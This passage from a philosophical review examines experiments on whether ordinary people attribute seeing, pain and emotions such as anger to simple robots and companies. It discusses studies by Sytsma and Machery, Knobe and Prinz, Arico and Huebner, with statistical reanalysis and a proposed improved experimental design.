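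The support is fairly weak, however. The differences between isoamyl acetate and the two familiar smells only just reach significance (p = 0.02 for banana and 0.04 for vomit), and the third study's overall analysis found no effect of smell type. The result for vomit is harder for the account to explain. Vomit smells far more unpleasant than banana smells pleasant, yet people were as willing to say the robot smelled one as the other, and much more willing to say it smelled either than that it felt pain. Participants may also have rated isoamyl acetate highly because a chemical name made them think of a sensor, something like a smoke alarm.

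Averages near 4 can also come from disagreement rather than indecision. In the second study, the 28 people who judged whether Jimmy smelled banana gave answers with a standard deviation of 2.42. Answers spread evenly from 1 to 7 would have a standard deviation of 2, so these must have leaned towards the two ends of the scale. Many people were confident that Jimmy smelled banana, and many were confident that it didn't. A general reluctance to attribute pleasant states to robots doesn't explain this split.

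The philosophers Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan later found that people's attributions of smells and felt emotions to a simple robot did not depend on valence. In *Revisiting the Valence Account*, Sytsma (2013) also presented new evidence against the account and proposed another explanation, based on where people think colours and pains are located.

### Seeing red or only detecting it

Several philosophers have objected that "saw red" is ambiguous. It could mean only that Jimmy picked up information about the colour of the box, much as a thermostat detects that a room is cold. "Felt pain" doesn't have an equally familiar use of this kind, so the same person could say that Jimmy saw red and deny that it felt pain. If the objection is right, participants never credited Jimmy with a felt state, and people who fully shared the philosophers' concept could have given the same ratings.

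Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols tested the objection by giving people other ways to describe what the robot did. Participants read about Jimmy or Timmy moving a green box, then chose from a list all the statements that seemed right. The options included "detected green", "saw green", "located the green box" and "identified the green box". 28% (7 of 25) agreed that Jimmy saw green, compared with 57% (16 of 28) for Timmy. Fiala and colleagues concluded that Sytsma and Machery's participants had said "saw" because they had no better word for what the robot did.

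Sytsma noticed that 43% of people did not agree that Timmy saw green and half did not agree that he detected it, even though Timmy is a normal human who has just found a green box by looking for it. Something about the list of statements seemed to discourage people from agreeing. It might have been the phrase "saw green", which sounds strange next to "located the green box", or the order of the statements. Participants who thought "detected" and "saw" meant the same might also have chosen whichever came first.

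Sytsma changed these features one at a time, with non-philosophers and a blue box. With the original wording and order, 42% said that Jimmy saw blue. When "saw blue" became "saw the blue box", slightly more than half agreed. The share rose again when "saw" came first on the list. In the last version, which left out "detected", 69% agreed (44 of 64 people, as calculated from the reported test statistic). These participants could have chosen "located" or "identified" to describe what Jimmy did, and most chose "saw" as well.

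This shows that people are willing to say a simple robot "saw" something even when they have alternatives, but it doesn't show what they mean by the word. Sytsma thinks people treat "see" and "detect" as synonyms in a case like this, which could have two explanations. People may have only one idea of seeing, which has nothing to do with how seeing feels, as Sytsma and Machery's argument requires. Or they may have two, and use the less demanding one for robots. Under either explanation, we would expect most people to agree that Jimmy saw the box.

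The comparison with Timmy gives some support to the second explanation. In the original study, non-philosophers rated him 0.83 points higher than Jimmy for seeing red. In Sytsma's first follow-up, 67.5% said that Timmy saw blue, compared with 42% for Jimmy. Both found the right box, so people who said that only Timmy saw the colour must have thought that seeing takes more than success at the task. They may have thought that it requires an experience, though they could also have had eyes in mind.

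In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) extended the original study across cultures and asked some participants whether the robot was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain". They reasoned that "experience" is often used for phenomenal consciousness and so should bring felt states to mind even if "see" does not. The results matched the original ones. People tended to say that the robot both saw and experienced red, but were reluctant to say that it felt or experienced pain.

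Sytsma and Fischer found that everyday uses of "experience" mostly refer to knowledge or to public events, so that reply is weaker than it would be if people used the word as philosophers do. Sytsma and Machery had dismissed this test in their original article because "experience" is a technical term in philosophy and ordinarily means something like a significant encounter, as with a bear in the woods. They were defending themselves against critics who expected people to deny that Jimmy experiences red, but the same reasoning applies when people agree that it does.

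### Doubts about using robots at all

Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, questions the use of robots in these experiments. Asking whether a robot sees red or feels frustrated may only make sense to people who already think of the robot as something that has experiences. Other participants still have to circle a number, so they might look for some sense in which the statement could be true. They could say the robot "saw red" because it found the box, but they may not find a similar sense in which it "felt pain".

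In *There is nothing it is like to see red*, Peressini argues that there is something it is like to be a whole being, but not something it is like to be in each of its separate states. If ordinary people think this way, they would first decide whether there is anything it is like to be the robot Jimmy. If they decided there isn't, they could still say that it sees, remembers and plans without supposing that it has any felt states. Their different answers about red and pain would then show nothing about whether they have the concept of phenomenal consciousness.

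To study people's ideas about experiencers directly, Peressini explained the term "experiencer" to participants. They read that each of us has an "inner life", whereas thermostats, burglar alarms and bread machines can monitor their surroundings without having one. Peressini concluded that people do have an idea of felt qualities, although, unlike many philosophers, they think of these qualities as physical.

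Wyrwa, following Sytsma, objects that the explanation taught participants the distinction Peressini wanted to find, so their answers might show how people use a concept they have just learned. *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma 2018) likewise argues that the new data do not undermine the original conclusion. These replies seem fair against Peressini's positive claim, but they don't remove the worry about robots. "Did Jimmy see red?" may not prompt people to use the concept of an experiencer, and a critic can point this out without having shown that people possess the concept.

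Wyrwa argues more generally that these experiments are informative about how people attribute particular mental states but provide little evidence about whether people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. Researchers would first need to establish which answers would show that people have this concept, and Wyrwa thinks they haven't done so adequately. That seems right about the argument from Jimmy. The ratings are good evidence that people use "see" and "feel pain" differently when describing robots, whether or not they have the concept.

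### Colours on objects and pains in bodies

According to Sytsma's later explanation, people think colours and pains are both qualities of things outside the mind. They think red is on the surface of the box, whether or not anyone looks at it, and pain is in the injured hand or foot. To them, seeing red or feeling pain means perceiving a quality that is already there. So they think Jimmy can see red because the box in front of it is red. They think it can't feel pain because its arms are metal, and only soft, fleshy parts can have pain in them.

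Sytsma tested this with stories about a woman called Susan who loses a hand in an accident. In one version, doctors replace it with a hard, metallic robotic hand. In the other, she receives a soft, fleshy bioengineered one. The new hand is then injured. Participants were more likely to say that Susan felt pain if the hand was fleshy. When Susan lost her eyes instead, participants were just as likely to say she could see red with robotic eyes as with bioengineered ones.

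Susan is a human with a human mind in every version, so people can't have denied her pain because they thought she couldn't feel anything. Valence doesn't explain the difference either, since pain would be equally unpleasant in either hand. But people may have been thinking about how the hand was wired, and not about where pain is. Most people know that cameras can detect colours, but few have heard of a metal hand with pain sensors connected to its owner's nerves. They could conclude that no signal would reach Susan's brain, even if they thought that pain was purely a feeling.

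The explanation also fits smell less well than it fits red and pain. If a smell belongs to the banana, as a colour belongs to a box, people should say that Jimmy smells it, but they were split over whether Jimmy smelled banana and vomit. Sytsma's account would need a further assumption about smell, for example that people think smelling requires a nose in a way that seeing doesn't require an eye.

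### Pains that nobody feels

If people think of pain as a quality of an injured body, they should accept that pain can exist when nobody feels it. Most philosophers find the idea of unfelt pain absurd. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid wrote that pain "when it is not felt, has no existence", and many later philosophers have assumed that ordinary people agree.

Reuter and Sytsma tested whether non-philosophers think pain can go unfelt, using cases that philosophers had offered as proof that it can't. In one, seriously injured soldiers behave normally during a battle, deny feeling any pain, and report severe pain only afterwards. Of 57 people, 70.2% said that during the battle an injured soldier "has a pain but doesn't feel it", and the rest said he has no pain. In another case, a factory worker burns her hand and takes a painkiller, and the hand then doesn't hurt when the doctor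 presses it. Of 67 people, 67.2% said there was still a pain in her hand.

The people in these stories eventually feel pain, so participants might have thought of it as one continuous pain that was noticed only some of the time. Reuter and Sytsma therefore wrote a version in which a soldier is shot through the leg, says he feels no pain, and dies before he can feel any. Of 97 participants, 67% still said that he had a pain.

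Other results support this. When people are told that an antidepressant has just made a woman feel as if there is a pain in her ankle, 65% think it possible that she merely hallucinated the pain. Most people also say that conjoined twins who kick a rock with a shared foot feel the same pain, not two. Kim and colleagues, in *Where is your pain*, asked Americans and South Koreans about referred pain, which people feel in one part of the body although the damage is in another. Both groups tended to treat pains as states of the body.

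The results are less one-sided when people answer general questions. When 204 people chose whether all, most, some or no pains are felt, 46% said "all", the most common answer. Some of them probably meant that every pain is felt at some time. When the options specified how much of the time people feel a pain they have, only 8.5% of 106 people said "all of the time".

Borg, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *Pain priors, polyeidism, and predictive power*, argue that people sometimes think of pain as bodily and sometimes as mental. They call this view polyeidic, meaning "many ideas". When people think of pain as bodily, they take it to be a property of damaged tissue, which can exist without a feeling of pain and be absent when the feeling occurs. When they think of it as mental, they take it to be the conscious experience itself. Someone might think of pain as bodily when looking at a wound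 and as mental when a headache has no visible cause. People may also differ in which conception comes to them more easily. Another proposal is that the word "pain" has two related senses, as "book" can mean either a text or a copy of it.

Borg and colleagues also point out that many people, if asked whether pain is in the mind, would take the question to suggest that the pain isn't real, and say no for that reason. Experiments with injured soldiers and burnt hands may also push answers toward the body, because they draw attention to the injury. About two-thirds of people still accept unfelt pain in case after case, which counts against the philosophers' claim that common sense rules it out. But given these influences on people's answers, Sytsma can't assume that participants had the bodily conception in mind when they read about Jimmy.

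Participants could therefore have had at least two reasons for giving the robot a low rating for pain. Someone with the bodily conception could reason that metal arms contain no pain, so Jimmy had none to feel. Someone with the mental conception could reason that pain is a feeling and that robots don't have feelings. Only the second person has denied that machines can feel, and the first might even accept that a robot could hallucinate a pain, as Jenny may have done. The average of 2.54 doesn't show how many people reasoned each way.

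### What this means for anger and fear

Neither seeing red nor feeling pain is an emotion, so the contrast between them can't support the claim that people think machines have emotions without feeling them. Its implications for emotions depend on why people denied that Jimmy felt pain. If they thought that metal can't feel pain, nothing follows about anger, because people locate pain, but not anger, in an injured arm. If they thought that robots can't feel anything, they should also deny that a robot feels angry, but they could still think that it judges something to be an insult.

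Participants may also have been repeating something they had learned. Fiala and colleagues call it practically a truism in our culture that robots can't have pain or emotions. They expected this belief to make people unwilling to credit robots with mental states in general. Sytsma replied that it gives people a reason to deny robots pain and emotion in particular. Participants did deny them, and their average rating for whether Jimmy felt anger was only 3.06. If they were repeating this belief about robots, we can't tell from the low ratings whether they think anger is a feeling or a judgement.

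Studies of unfelt pain show that people can distinguish a state from the feeling of it even where most philosophers see no difference, so researchers shouldn't assume that "angry" and "feels angry" mean the same to the people they question. But a wounded soldier who feels nothing still has a wound, and people can say that the pain is there. Anger involves no such injury, so if an angry person feels nothing, whatever remains of the anger would have to be something else, such as a judgement or a readiness to retaliate.

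The dispute over "see" applies to emotion words too. People who agree that a robot is angry might mean only that it acts the way angry people do, just as those who agreed that Jimmy saw red might have meant only that it found the right box.

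## Being upset and feeling upset: tests on companies and robots

The most direct way to test the emotion-without-feeling claim is to see whether people accept "it is upset" but reject "it is feeling upset" about the same being. The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) compared sentences like these, but about a company rather than a machine. Companies are a useful comparison because they take in information, pursue goals and make plans, but have no living body of their own.

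### Acme Corporation and the enchanted chair

In one study, Knobe and Prinz asked people to rate ten sentences about "Acme Corp." from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences attributed intentional states, such as believing that the profit margin will soon increase, and their average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6. The other five attributed states that Knobe and Prinz regarded as phenomenally conscious, such as experiencing great joy or vividly imagining a purple square. These sentences averaged between 2.1 and 4.7.

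There are two reasons why someone might reject "Acme Corp. is feeling upset". They might think that a company can't be upset at all, or that it can be upset but can't feel anything. Knobe and Prinz expected the second. In a later study they gave some participants sentences with the word "feeling" and others sentences without it. Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* (2009), reproduce the average ratings:

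| Sentence | Average |
|---|---|
| Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision. | 6.1 |
| Acme Corp. is feeling regret. | 2.8 |
| Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling. | 5.3 |
| Acme Corp. is feeling upset. | 1.9 |

The averages for being upset and regretting are well above the midpoint of 4, and those for feeling upset and feeling regret are well below it. The emotion-without-feeling claim predicts this pattern, though these results are for companies.

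Knobe and Prinz inferred that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. On their account, something that feels upset must meet the conditions for being upset and also be phenomenally conscious, which people think companies are not. Sytsma and Machery later concluded from their experiments with the robot Jimmy that ordinary people do not have this concept.

Knobe and Prinz also tested whether people think companies can't feel because companies are physically too unlike humans. They described a chair that a sorceress has given a mind, so that it thinks, plans, makes requests and complains when people don't carry them out properly. Answers to "Can the enchanted chair feel happy or sad?" averaged 5.6, compared with 1.8 for the same question about Acme. Since a chair is also physically unlike a human, Knobe and Prinz suggested that people might instead deny feelings to beings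 made up of other beings.

The story states that the chair has a mind, so participants may have been going along with the magic. Even so, people evidently don't think a thing must be alive, or have flesh, to feel happy. If they deny feelings to robots, the reason can't just be that robots are manufactured.

The ratings for being upset and for regret are harder to interpret than they look, because participants were judging how natural a sentence sounds. Companies routinely use "regrets" in announcements, such as when an airline regrets any inconvenience caused by a delay. Someone could therefore find "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" perfectly natural while thinking that no company literally regrets anything.

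Another of Knobe and Prinz's sentences, "Acme Corp. is getting depressed", doesn't fit their account very well. They counted it among the five that attribute phenomenally conscious states, and Knobe's article in Scientific American lists it with sentences that attribute feelings, but it doesn't contain the word "feeling" or "experiencing". If people are willing to attribute emotions to companies as long as nobody mentions feelings, it should have sounded about as natural as "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling". But it averaged 1.9 when Sytsma and Machery repeated the study. Perhaps people think of depression as more of a feeling than being upset is, but then whether a sentence contains the word "feeling" can't be what determines how natural it sounds.

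### Sentences that differ in two ways

The comparison also has a flaw. "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" lacks the word "feeling", but unlike "Acme Corp. is feeling upset", it also specifies what the company is upset about. The regret sentences have the same problem. People might have preferred the first sentence in each pair simply because it includes this extra information.

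Sytsma and Machery tested this by moving the "about" phrase from the sentence without "feeling" to the one with it. They asked 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh to rate either "Acme Corporation is upset" or "Acme Corporation is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling", and did the same for regret. The table below compares their average ratings (SM) with Knobe and Prinz's (KP).

| | No object named | Object named |
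|---|---|---|
| Upset, without "feeling" | 3.0 (SM) | 5.3 (KP) |
| Upset, with "feeling" | 1.9 (KP) | 3.9 (SM) |
| Regret, without "feeling" | 3.2 (SM) | 6.1 (KP) |
| Regret, with "feeling" | 2.8 (KP) | 3.9 (SM) |

With the objects swapped, the sentences with "feeling" got higher ratings, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.059 for upset and 0.15 for regret). Sytsma and Machery concluded that the objects probably caused Knobe and Prinz's result, and they doubted that people take "feeling upset" to mean anything more than being upset.

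The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second, because the swapped sentences also differ in two ways. Suppose that naming an object raises a rating by *o* points, that adding "feeling" lowers it by *f* points, and that both effects are the same in the two studies. In Knobe and Prinz's pair the effects add up, so for "upset" *o* + *f* = 5.3 − 1.9 = 3.4. In Sytsma and Machery's pair they partly cancel, so *o* − *f* = 3.9 − 3.0 = 0.9. Together, these equations give *o* = 2.15 and *f* = 1.25. The same calculation for regret gives *o* = 2.0 and *f* = 1.3.

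On these figures, the object affects the rating more, but the word "feeling" still lowers it by more than a point. The estimate is rough because it combines two small studies with different participants and assumes that the two effects don't influence each other. One of the sentences, "Acme Corporation regrets", is grammatically incomplete, which probably lowered its rating and made the estimated effect of "feeling" smaller.

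The word "feeling" doesn't always lower ratings. In a quick follow-up to the study with ten sentences, Knobe and Prinz found that "Acme Corp. is feeling a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising" averaged 3.9, while the same sentence with "experiencing" averaged 2.9. The "experiencing" version had sounded surprisingly natural to people in the original study, which Knobe and Prinz attributed to chance. With averages this unstable, a one-point difference between separate groups of participants is unreliable.

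To separate the two effects properly, researchers need all four kinds of sentence in one study. Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, wrote them for twelve groups, including companies, a sorority, a battalion and the FBI. These are the four about McDonald's:

| | No object named | Object named |
|---|---|---|
| Without "feeling" | McDonalds is upset. | McDonalds is upset about the court's recent ruling. |
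| With "feeling" | McDonalds is feeling upset. | McDonalds is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling. |

Arico also wrote versions about a named person instead of a group, such as "Donald is feeling upset". Without these, a low rating for "McDonalds is feeling upset" could mean that the sentence sounds odd whoever it is about. Going by the published test statistics, 29 people rated the sentences about groups and 32 rated those about individuals.

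Naming what the state was about made a large difference to the ratings for groups (p < 0.001), with or without the word "feeling", but no significant difference for individuals (p = 0.89). The word "feeling" had no significant effect, whether the sentence named what the state was about (p = 0.53) or not (p = 0.20). The contrast between being upset and feeling upset therefore disappeared when the sentences differed in only one respect at a time.

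Of the three studies, this one is the best designed for testing what effect the word "feeling" has, and it is strong evidence against Knobe and Prinz's interpretation of their results. But it doesn't quite settle whether the word makes a difference for emotions. Only seven of the twelve sets of sentences are clearly about emotions or moods. The others are about states such as exhaustion, pressure and sudden urges, so the overall result could hide an effect on the emotions alone. Most philosophers would say that one of the sentences without "feeling", "The battalion is in excruciating pain", clearly attributes a felt state. Only 29 people rated the groups, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

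The result also has two possible explanations. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel suggested to Arico that people might attribute felt states even when a sentence lacks the word "feeling". If they take "McDonalds is upset" to mean that McDonald's feels upset, adding the word changes nothing. Alternatively, people may use "feeling" loosely when they talk about groups. Arico suggests that in "The Giants felt proud after they won the Super Bowl", "felt proud" might mean less than it would for a single player. Arico prefers a different account but accepts that the data fit this one too.

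Kriegel suggests that people don't distinguish being upset from feeling upset, which would contradict the claim that people attribute emotions but not feelings to companies. If people use "feeling" loosely, however, they might still think companies have emotions without really feeling them, and comparing "is upset" with "is feeling upset" couldn't detect this.

### What a company cannot do

Sytsma and Machery also objected to the study with ten sentences because companies can't smile, laugh or wag a tail, and that alone might make "Acme Corp. is now experiencing great joy" sound odd. This objection later led them to compare a robot with a student who behaves in the same way.

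To show how sharply people distinguish what companies and individuals can do, Sytsma and Machery gave 22 people ten sentences about behaviour. Five described things that companies do, such as suing a competitor or building a new factory. The other five described things that only individuals do, such as walking the dog, napping on a sofa bed or eating a burrito with hot sauce. The other 51 participants rated Knobe and Prinz's original ten sentences. Averaging each set of five gives these figures:

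| Sentences about Acme | Average |
|---|---|
| Behaviour typical of companies | 6.5 |
| Behaviour typical of individuals | 1.5 |
| Intentional states | 6.0 |
| States Knobe and Prinz regarded as phenomenally conscious | 2.4 |

The gap between the two kinds of behaviour is even larger than the gap between the two kinds of mental state. Sytsma and Machery argue that someone with no concept of phenomenal consciousness could therefore have given the same ratings for joy and pain by associating these states with things a company can't do. Depression, for example, has familiar symptoms that include sleeplessness, changes in appetite and headaches. "Acme Corporation has insomnia" averaged 2.0, close to the 1.9 for "Acme Corporation is getting depressed".

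A difference between companies and individuals can explain why people treat two sentences about the same company differently, though Arico doubts this. The explanation works if some mental states are tied to behaviour that companies share with individuals and others are not. For example, a company can show that it intends to release a product by holding a product launch, but joy is mostly expressed through faces and voices, which companies don't have.

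The behaviour sentences show that people know companies can't eat burritos, and that this knowledge could explain the other ratings. They don't show that people actually reason this way. A person who thinks companies have no feelings would have given the twenty sentences the same ratings as someone who reasons this way.

Knobe and Prinz had anticipated the objection, arguing that a company can be in a state with the same functional role as depression, meaning the same typical causes and effects. Suppose one department of Microsoft monitors cash flow and warns the others when it falls too low. The other departments stop work on their projects and reflect on what they have been doing wrong. This is at least similar to depression in a person, who also becomes inactive after a setback and broods on past mistakes.

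Sytsma and Machery replied that it doesn't matter whether a company could be organised like this if participants don't imagine that Acme is. They also suspected that people think of depression more concretely, for example as lying awake at night. They tested this with a story that describes Acme's state explicitly. A stockbroker called John tells investors that depression is a drop in activity that follows a bad situation and gives time to reflect. He explains that Acme is in exactly this state and advises them to wait before buying shares. In one version he says that Acme "is depressed", and in the other that it "is feeling depressed". Neither sentence names an object, so this time the word "feeling" is the only difference.

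Among 48 students, "is depressed" averaged 4.1 and "is feeling depressed" averaged 4.0. The study was too small to rule out a small effect of the word "feeling", but the published figures make a true difference of much more than one point unlikely. Knobe and Prinz had found gaps of more than three points.

Both averages are also at the midpoint. Although the story strongly encouraged participants to call the company depressed, on average they neither accepted nor rejected the description. This fits poorly with the idea that people attribute an emotional state to anything with the right functional organisation. Sytsma and Machery think participants saw John as redefining "depressed" and differed in how far they accepted his usage. Some may also have had in mind the economic sense of the word, in which a price or a market can be depressed.

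### The company or its members

Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, argue that people generally understand sentences about a group's mental states as being about various members of the group. For example, when a newspaper reports that a bank is furious about a new tax, readers probably picture some angry bankers.

Linguists call this a distributive reading. "The students are hungry" is distributive, because it is true only if individual students are hungry. "The students surrounded the building" isn't, because no student surrounded it alone. If "Acme is upset about the court's recent ruling" is distributive, it means people at Acme are upset about the ruling.

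This undermines the use of companies to test the emotion-without-feeling claim. A participant who accepts that Acme is upset would be attributing a human emotion to its directors, who can presumably feel it. That wouldn't show that the participant thinks something can be upset without feeling upset. Phelan also makes this point in a blog post, *The analytic functionalists were probably right*. He writes that judgements about groups are evidence that feelings require a body only if people are judging the group as something distinct from its members.

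The distributive reading would also help to explain Arico's results. When readers know what a group is upset about, they can see how the emotion concerns the group. McDonald's managers, for example, would be upset as managers about a court ruling against the company. "McDonalds is upset" gives no such clue, and it's hard to say which employees would have to be upset, or about what, for it to be true. "Donald is upset" doesn't have this problem, since there is only one Donald. And if a sentence about McDonald's is really about people, there is no reason for "feeling" to make it sound worse.

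It explains Knobe and Prinz's results less well on its own. If people always thought of the members, it isn't clear why "Acme Corp. is now experiencing great joy" should sound odd, since many employees could be joyful at once. The missing object may again have been the problem, or people may use the distributive reading only when a sentence suggests something the members would share. Knobe and Prinz also mention a study in which the difference between what people attributed to groups and to individuals was smaller in Hong Kong than in the United States.

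### A lawyer and a law firm

In most of these studies, participants judged single sentences with no story around them. In *Collective Emotions* (2025), Wu, Houlihan and colleagues instead told 150 people recruited online a story about either a lawyer or a law firm that buys very broad patents cheaply and uses them to extract settlements from small organisations. They excluded four participants who finished suspiciously fast.

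Each participant then read six of fifteen continuations, each written to suggest a particular emotion. In the guilt continuation, the former head of a small charity writes that the lawsuit forced it to close, and the lawyer or firm stops making new claims and starts giving money to food banks and homeless shelters. After each story, participants rated how much the lawyer or firm had experienced each of fifteen emotions, from guilt and fury to gratitude, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). They also rated fifteen appraisals, such as whether the situation mattered to the firm's goals, whether others had caused it and whether the firm could control the consequences.

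With fifteen stories and fifteen emotions, there were 225 average ratings each for the lawyer and the firm, and the two sets correlated at 0.97. When Wu and colleagues plotted the pairs, the points lay close to the line on which both ratings are equal, so people thought the firm was about as guilty, furious or grateful as the lawyer. The correlation alone wouldn't show this, because it would be just as high if every rating for the firm had been two points lower.

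This is strong evidence that people will attribute emotions to a company, even when the question asks what the firm "experienced". In Sytsma and Machery's study, "Acme Corporation is now experiencing great joy" had an average rating of only 2.9. All the explanations discussed so far could account for the difference. The stories say what each emotion is about, they describe the firm doing things a firm can do, such as donating to charity, and a law firm consists of lawyers, whom readers can easily imagine feeling guilty. Participants also had to rate fifteen emotions for every story, so someone who thought that firms have no emotions would have had to circle 1 ninety times.

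The appraisal ratings for the lawyer and the firm were nearly as similar, with a correlation of 0.94. Wu and colleagues also tested whether each appraisal predicted each emotion differently for the lawyer and the firm. They report significant differences for six of the 225 pairs, such as guilt and the need for an immediate response. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about eleven. So there is little sign that people connect appraisals with emotions differently when they think about a firm.

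This supports the evaluation part of the emotion-without-feeling claim. People seem to infer a firm's emotions from how the situation relates to its goals, standards and resources, as they do for a person. This doesn't show that they think the evaluation is the emotion, since they could equally use the situation to infer what the firm's lawyers feel.

The study provides no evidence on whether people deny that firms feel emotions. Wu and colleagues didn't ask whether the firm felt the guilt it had experienced, and they note that they left out bodily responses, such as turning pale or having a faster heartbeat, for which answers about the firm and the lawyer might have differed. One of the appraisals was whether the situation was a "hedonically positive or pleasant experience" for the lawyer or firm, but a pleasant experience can just mean an event that went well. Sytsma and Fischer found that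 everyday uses of "experience" rarely refer to mental states.

### Was Jimmy angry?

A robot avoids some of these problems. It has no members, so "the robot is angry" can't mean that its members are angry. It can also do the same things as a human in a simple task. For this reason, Sytsma and Machery recommended a fairly simple robot, which behaves more like a person than a company does. They advised against an android such as Data from *Star Trek* because it behaves so much like a person that people might credit it with every mental state.

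In one study, Sytsma and Machery asked some non-philosophers whether the robot Jimmy smelled a banana and others whether Jimmy felt anger. On the anger question, the 35 people who judged Jimmy gave an average rating of 3.06, reliably below the midpoint of 4. The 25 who judged Timmy, the student who behaved the same way, gave an average of 5.84.

Sytsma and Machery then repeated the experiment, asking whether Jimmy "was angry" instead of whether he felt anger. The change didn't affect people's answers, so they published only the ratings for feeling anger. They tried both versions to check their wording, but the comparison is the closest these studies come to directly testing whether people think a machine can have an emotion without feeling it.

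The simplest form of the claim is that people will say a robot is angry but deny that it feels angry. If so, the average for "was angry" should have been above the midpoint, or at least clearly higher than the average for "felt anger". It was neither, and people tended to deny both. Huebner's participants also refused to say that a robot feels happy. People therefore denied feelings to robots in more than one study, but the only study that tested whether they would call a robot angry did not find that they would.

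Some participants, however, must have thought that Jimmy did feel anger, because the standard deviation for the robot was 2.22, which is too large for everyone to have answered at or below the midpoint. There may also have been a few who would have said that he was angry without feeling it, but we can't count them because different people answered the two questions.

A defender of the cognitive theory, on which anger is a judgement that someone has wronged you, could also reasonably reply that participants may have doubted that a robot as simple as Jimmy could make such a judgement. They would then deny that it was angry even if they thought anger was only a judgement. The theory could therefore still be right about the folk concept of anger, but this reply doesn't support the claim that people attribute emotions without feelings to machines. At most, it means that the claim might be true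 of machines that people consider more capable.

### What a better test would vary

A better test would start with a robot that clearly makes the relevant evaluation. Participants could read about a warehouse robot whose colleague tells it, in front of others, that it is useless. The robot works out that the remark was unfair and that it will now get less important work, and it stops helping that colleague. Participants would then say whether three sentences are true: that the robot thinks the colleague wronged it, that it is angry about the remark, and that it feels angry about the remark. The last two sentences name the same object of anger and differ only in the words "is" and "feels".

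People's answers to all three sentences would distinguish views that the existing studies run together:

| What the participant thinks | Thinks it was wronged | Is angry | Feels angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger is an evaluation, and robots can evaluate but not feel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anger requires feeling, and robots can evaluate but not feel | Yes | No | No |
| Robots can neither evaluate nor feel | No | No | No |
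| Robots can evaluate and feel | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only people in the first row support the emotion-without-feeling claim. People in the second and third rows would have given Jimmy a low rating for anger however Sytsma and Machery asked the question, so those ratings can't show what people think anger is.

Some participants might give the answers in the first row because "angry" is a convenient description of how the robot behaves. To check, the researchers would need a second version of the story in which the robot does the same things without evaluating anything, for example because an operator has programmed it to stop helping anyone who says "useless". If people no longer call the robot angry, the evaluation matters to them; otherwise, they are going by its behaviour.

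A third version, with a human worker receiving the insult, would show whether "feels angry about the remark" sounds odd in itself. Arico's sentences about individuals served the same purpose. Asking participants whether the sentences are true, rather than how natural they sound, also avoids the problem with stock phrases such as "regrets".

To count how many people fall into each row, the researchers need the same people to judge all three sentences. But someone who sees "is angry" and "feels angry" next to each other may assume that the researchers want different answers and invent a distinction. The order of the sentences could also affect the answers, as Sytsma suspected it did for the list of statements about what Jimmy saw. The researchers should therefore vary the order and show each person in a separate group only one sentence. If far more people in that group accept "is angry" than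 "feels angry", the contrast doesn't come from seeing both sentences together.

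## What leads people to grant or deny feeling: bodies, functions and behaviour

People may deny that a robot feels angry because of what it is made of, what its makers built it to do, or how it behaves. Their reason affects whether they could still accept that it has emotions without feelings. Someone who thinks only living flesh can feel could still call a steel robot angry if they think of anger as a judgement. Someone who thinks a robot can't feel because nothing matters to it would probably also deny that it makes that judgement, and so would have no reason to call it angry.

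### Swapping the body and the brain

Huebner tested whether people consider a character's body, its brain or both when judging whether it has beliefs and feelings. He described an ordinary human, a human with a computer processor in place of a brain, a robot with a human brain, and a robot with a processor. In one experiment, 95 people each read about one of these characters and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that it believes that 2 + 2 = 4 and that it feels pain. In another, just over 100 people judged whether the character believes triangles have three sides and whether it feels happy when it gets what it wants.

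Huebner sorted the answers into "agree", "disagree" and "neither". He gave the exact counts for pain for the two mixed characters, and the remaining counts follow from his test statistics. These compare each set of answers with an even three-way split:

χ² = Σ (count − N/3)² ÷ (N/3)

Here N is the number of people who judged the character. For the robot with a processor, 28 people judged whether it feels happy, and χ² was 1.79. The only three whole numbers that add up to 28 and give this value are 11, 11 and 6. The formula doesn't show which count belongs to which answer, but when one group is much larger than the others, Huebner's comparisons between the characters leave little doubt about which answer that group gave.

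| Character | Feels pain | Feels happy |
|---|---|---|
| Human with a human brain | 18 of 22 agreed | 22 of 29 agreed |
| Human with a processor | 11 agreed, 8 disagreed, 6 neither | Groups of 12, 9 and 7 |
| Robot with a human brain | 9 agreed, 7 disagreed, 7 neither | 15 of 26 agreed |
| Robot with a processor | 14 of 25 disagreed | Groups of 11, 11 and 6 |

Most people granted beliefs to each of the four characters. By the same calculation, between 71% and 81% agreed that the character believes triangles have three sides, and the share was about the same for the robot with a processor as for the others.

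For pain, replacing either the body or the brain made clear agreement much weaker. Happiness seems to have depended more on the brain. Most people apparently agreed that the robot with a human brain feels happy, and its average rating did not differ significantly from the ordinary human's, whereas the averages for both characters with processors did. This would make sense if people think of pain as something in the body and happiness as something in the head, though the groups are too small for the contrast to be strong evidence. Scientific American reported that a human-looking body made people more willing to attribute feeling, whether it contained a brain or a processor. The counts for pain support this, but those for happiness are less clear.

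At most 11 of the 28 people who judged the robot with a processor disagreed that it feels happy, so Scientific American went too far when it also reported that people were not willing to say this. If nearly everyone had disagreed, this would be good evidence that people deny machines feelings. Instead, some people denied the feeling while others accepted it or couldn't decide, so "ordinary people" don't share a single view. The sample is small, however. If 11 of 28 disagreed, the share in the wider population could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%, so a narrow majority might still deny that such a robot feels happy.

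Huebner concluded that people attribute beliefs based on how a being processes information, but look for something more when they attribute feelings. To support this contrast, the difference between the characters would have to be reliably larger for feelings than for beliefs, and it wasn't in either experiment (p = 0.13 for pain and 0.16 for happiness). With about 25 people per character, the experiments could easily have missed a real contrast, so Huebner's conclusion is plausible but not yet well supported.

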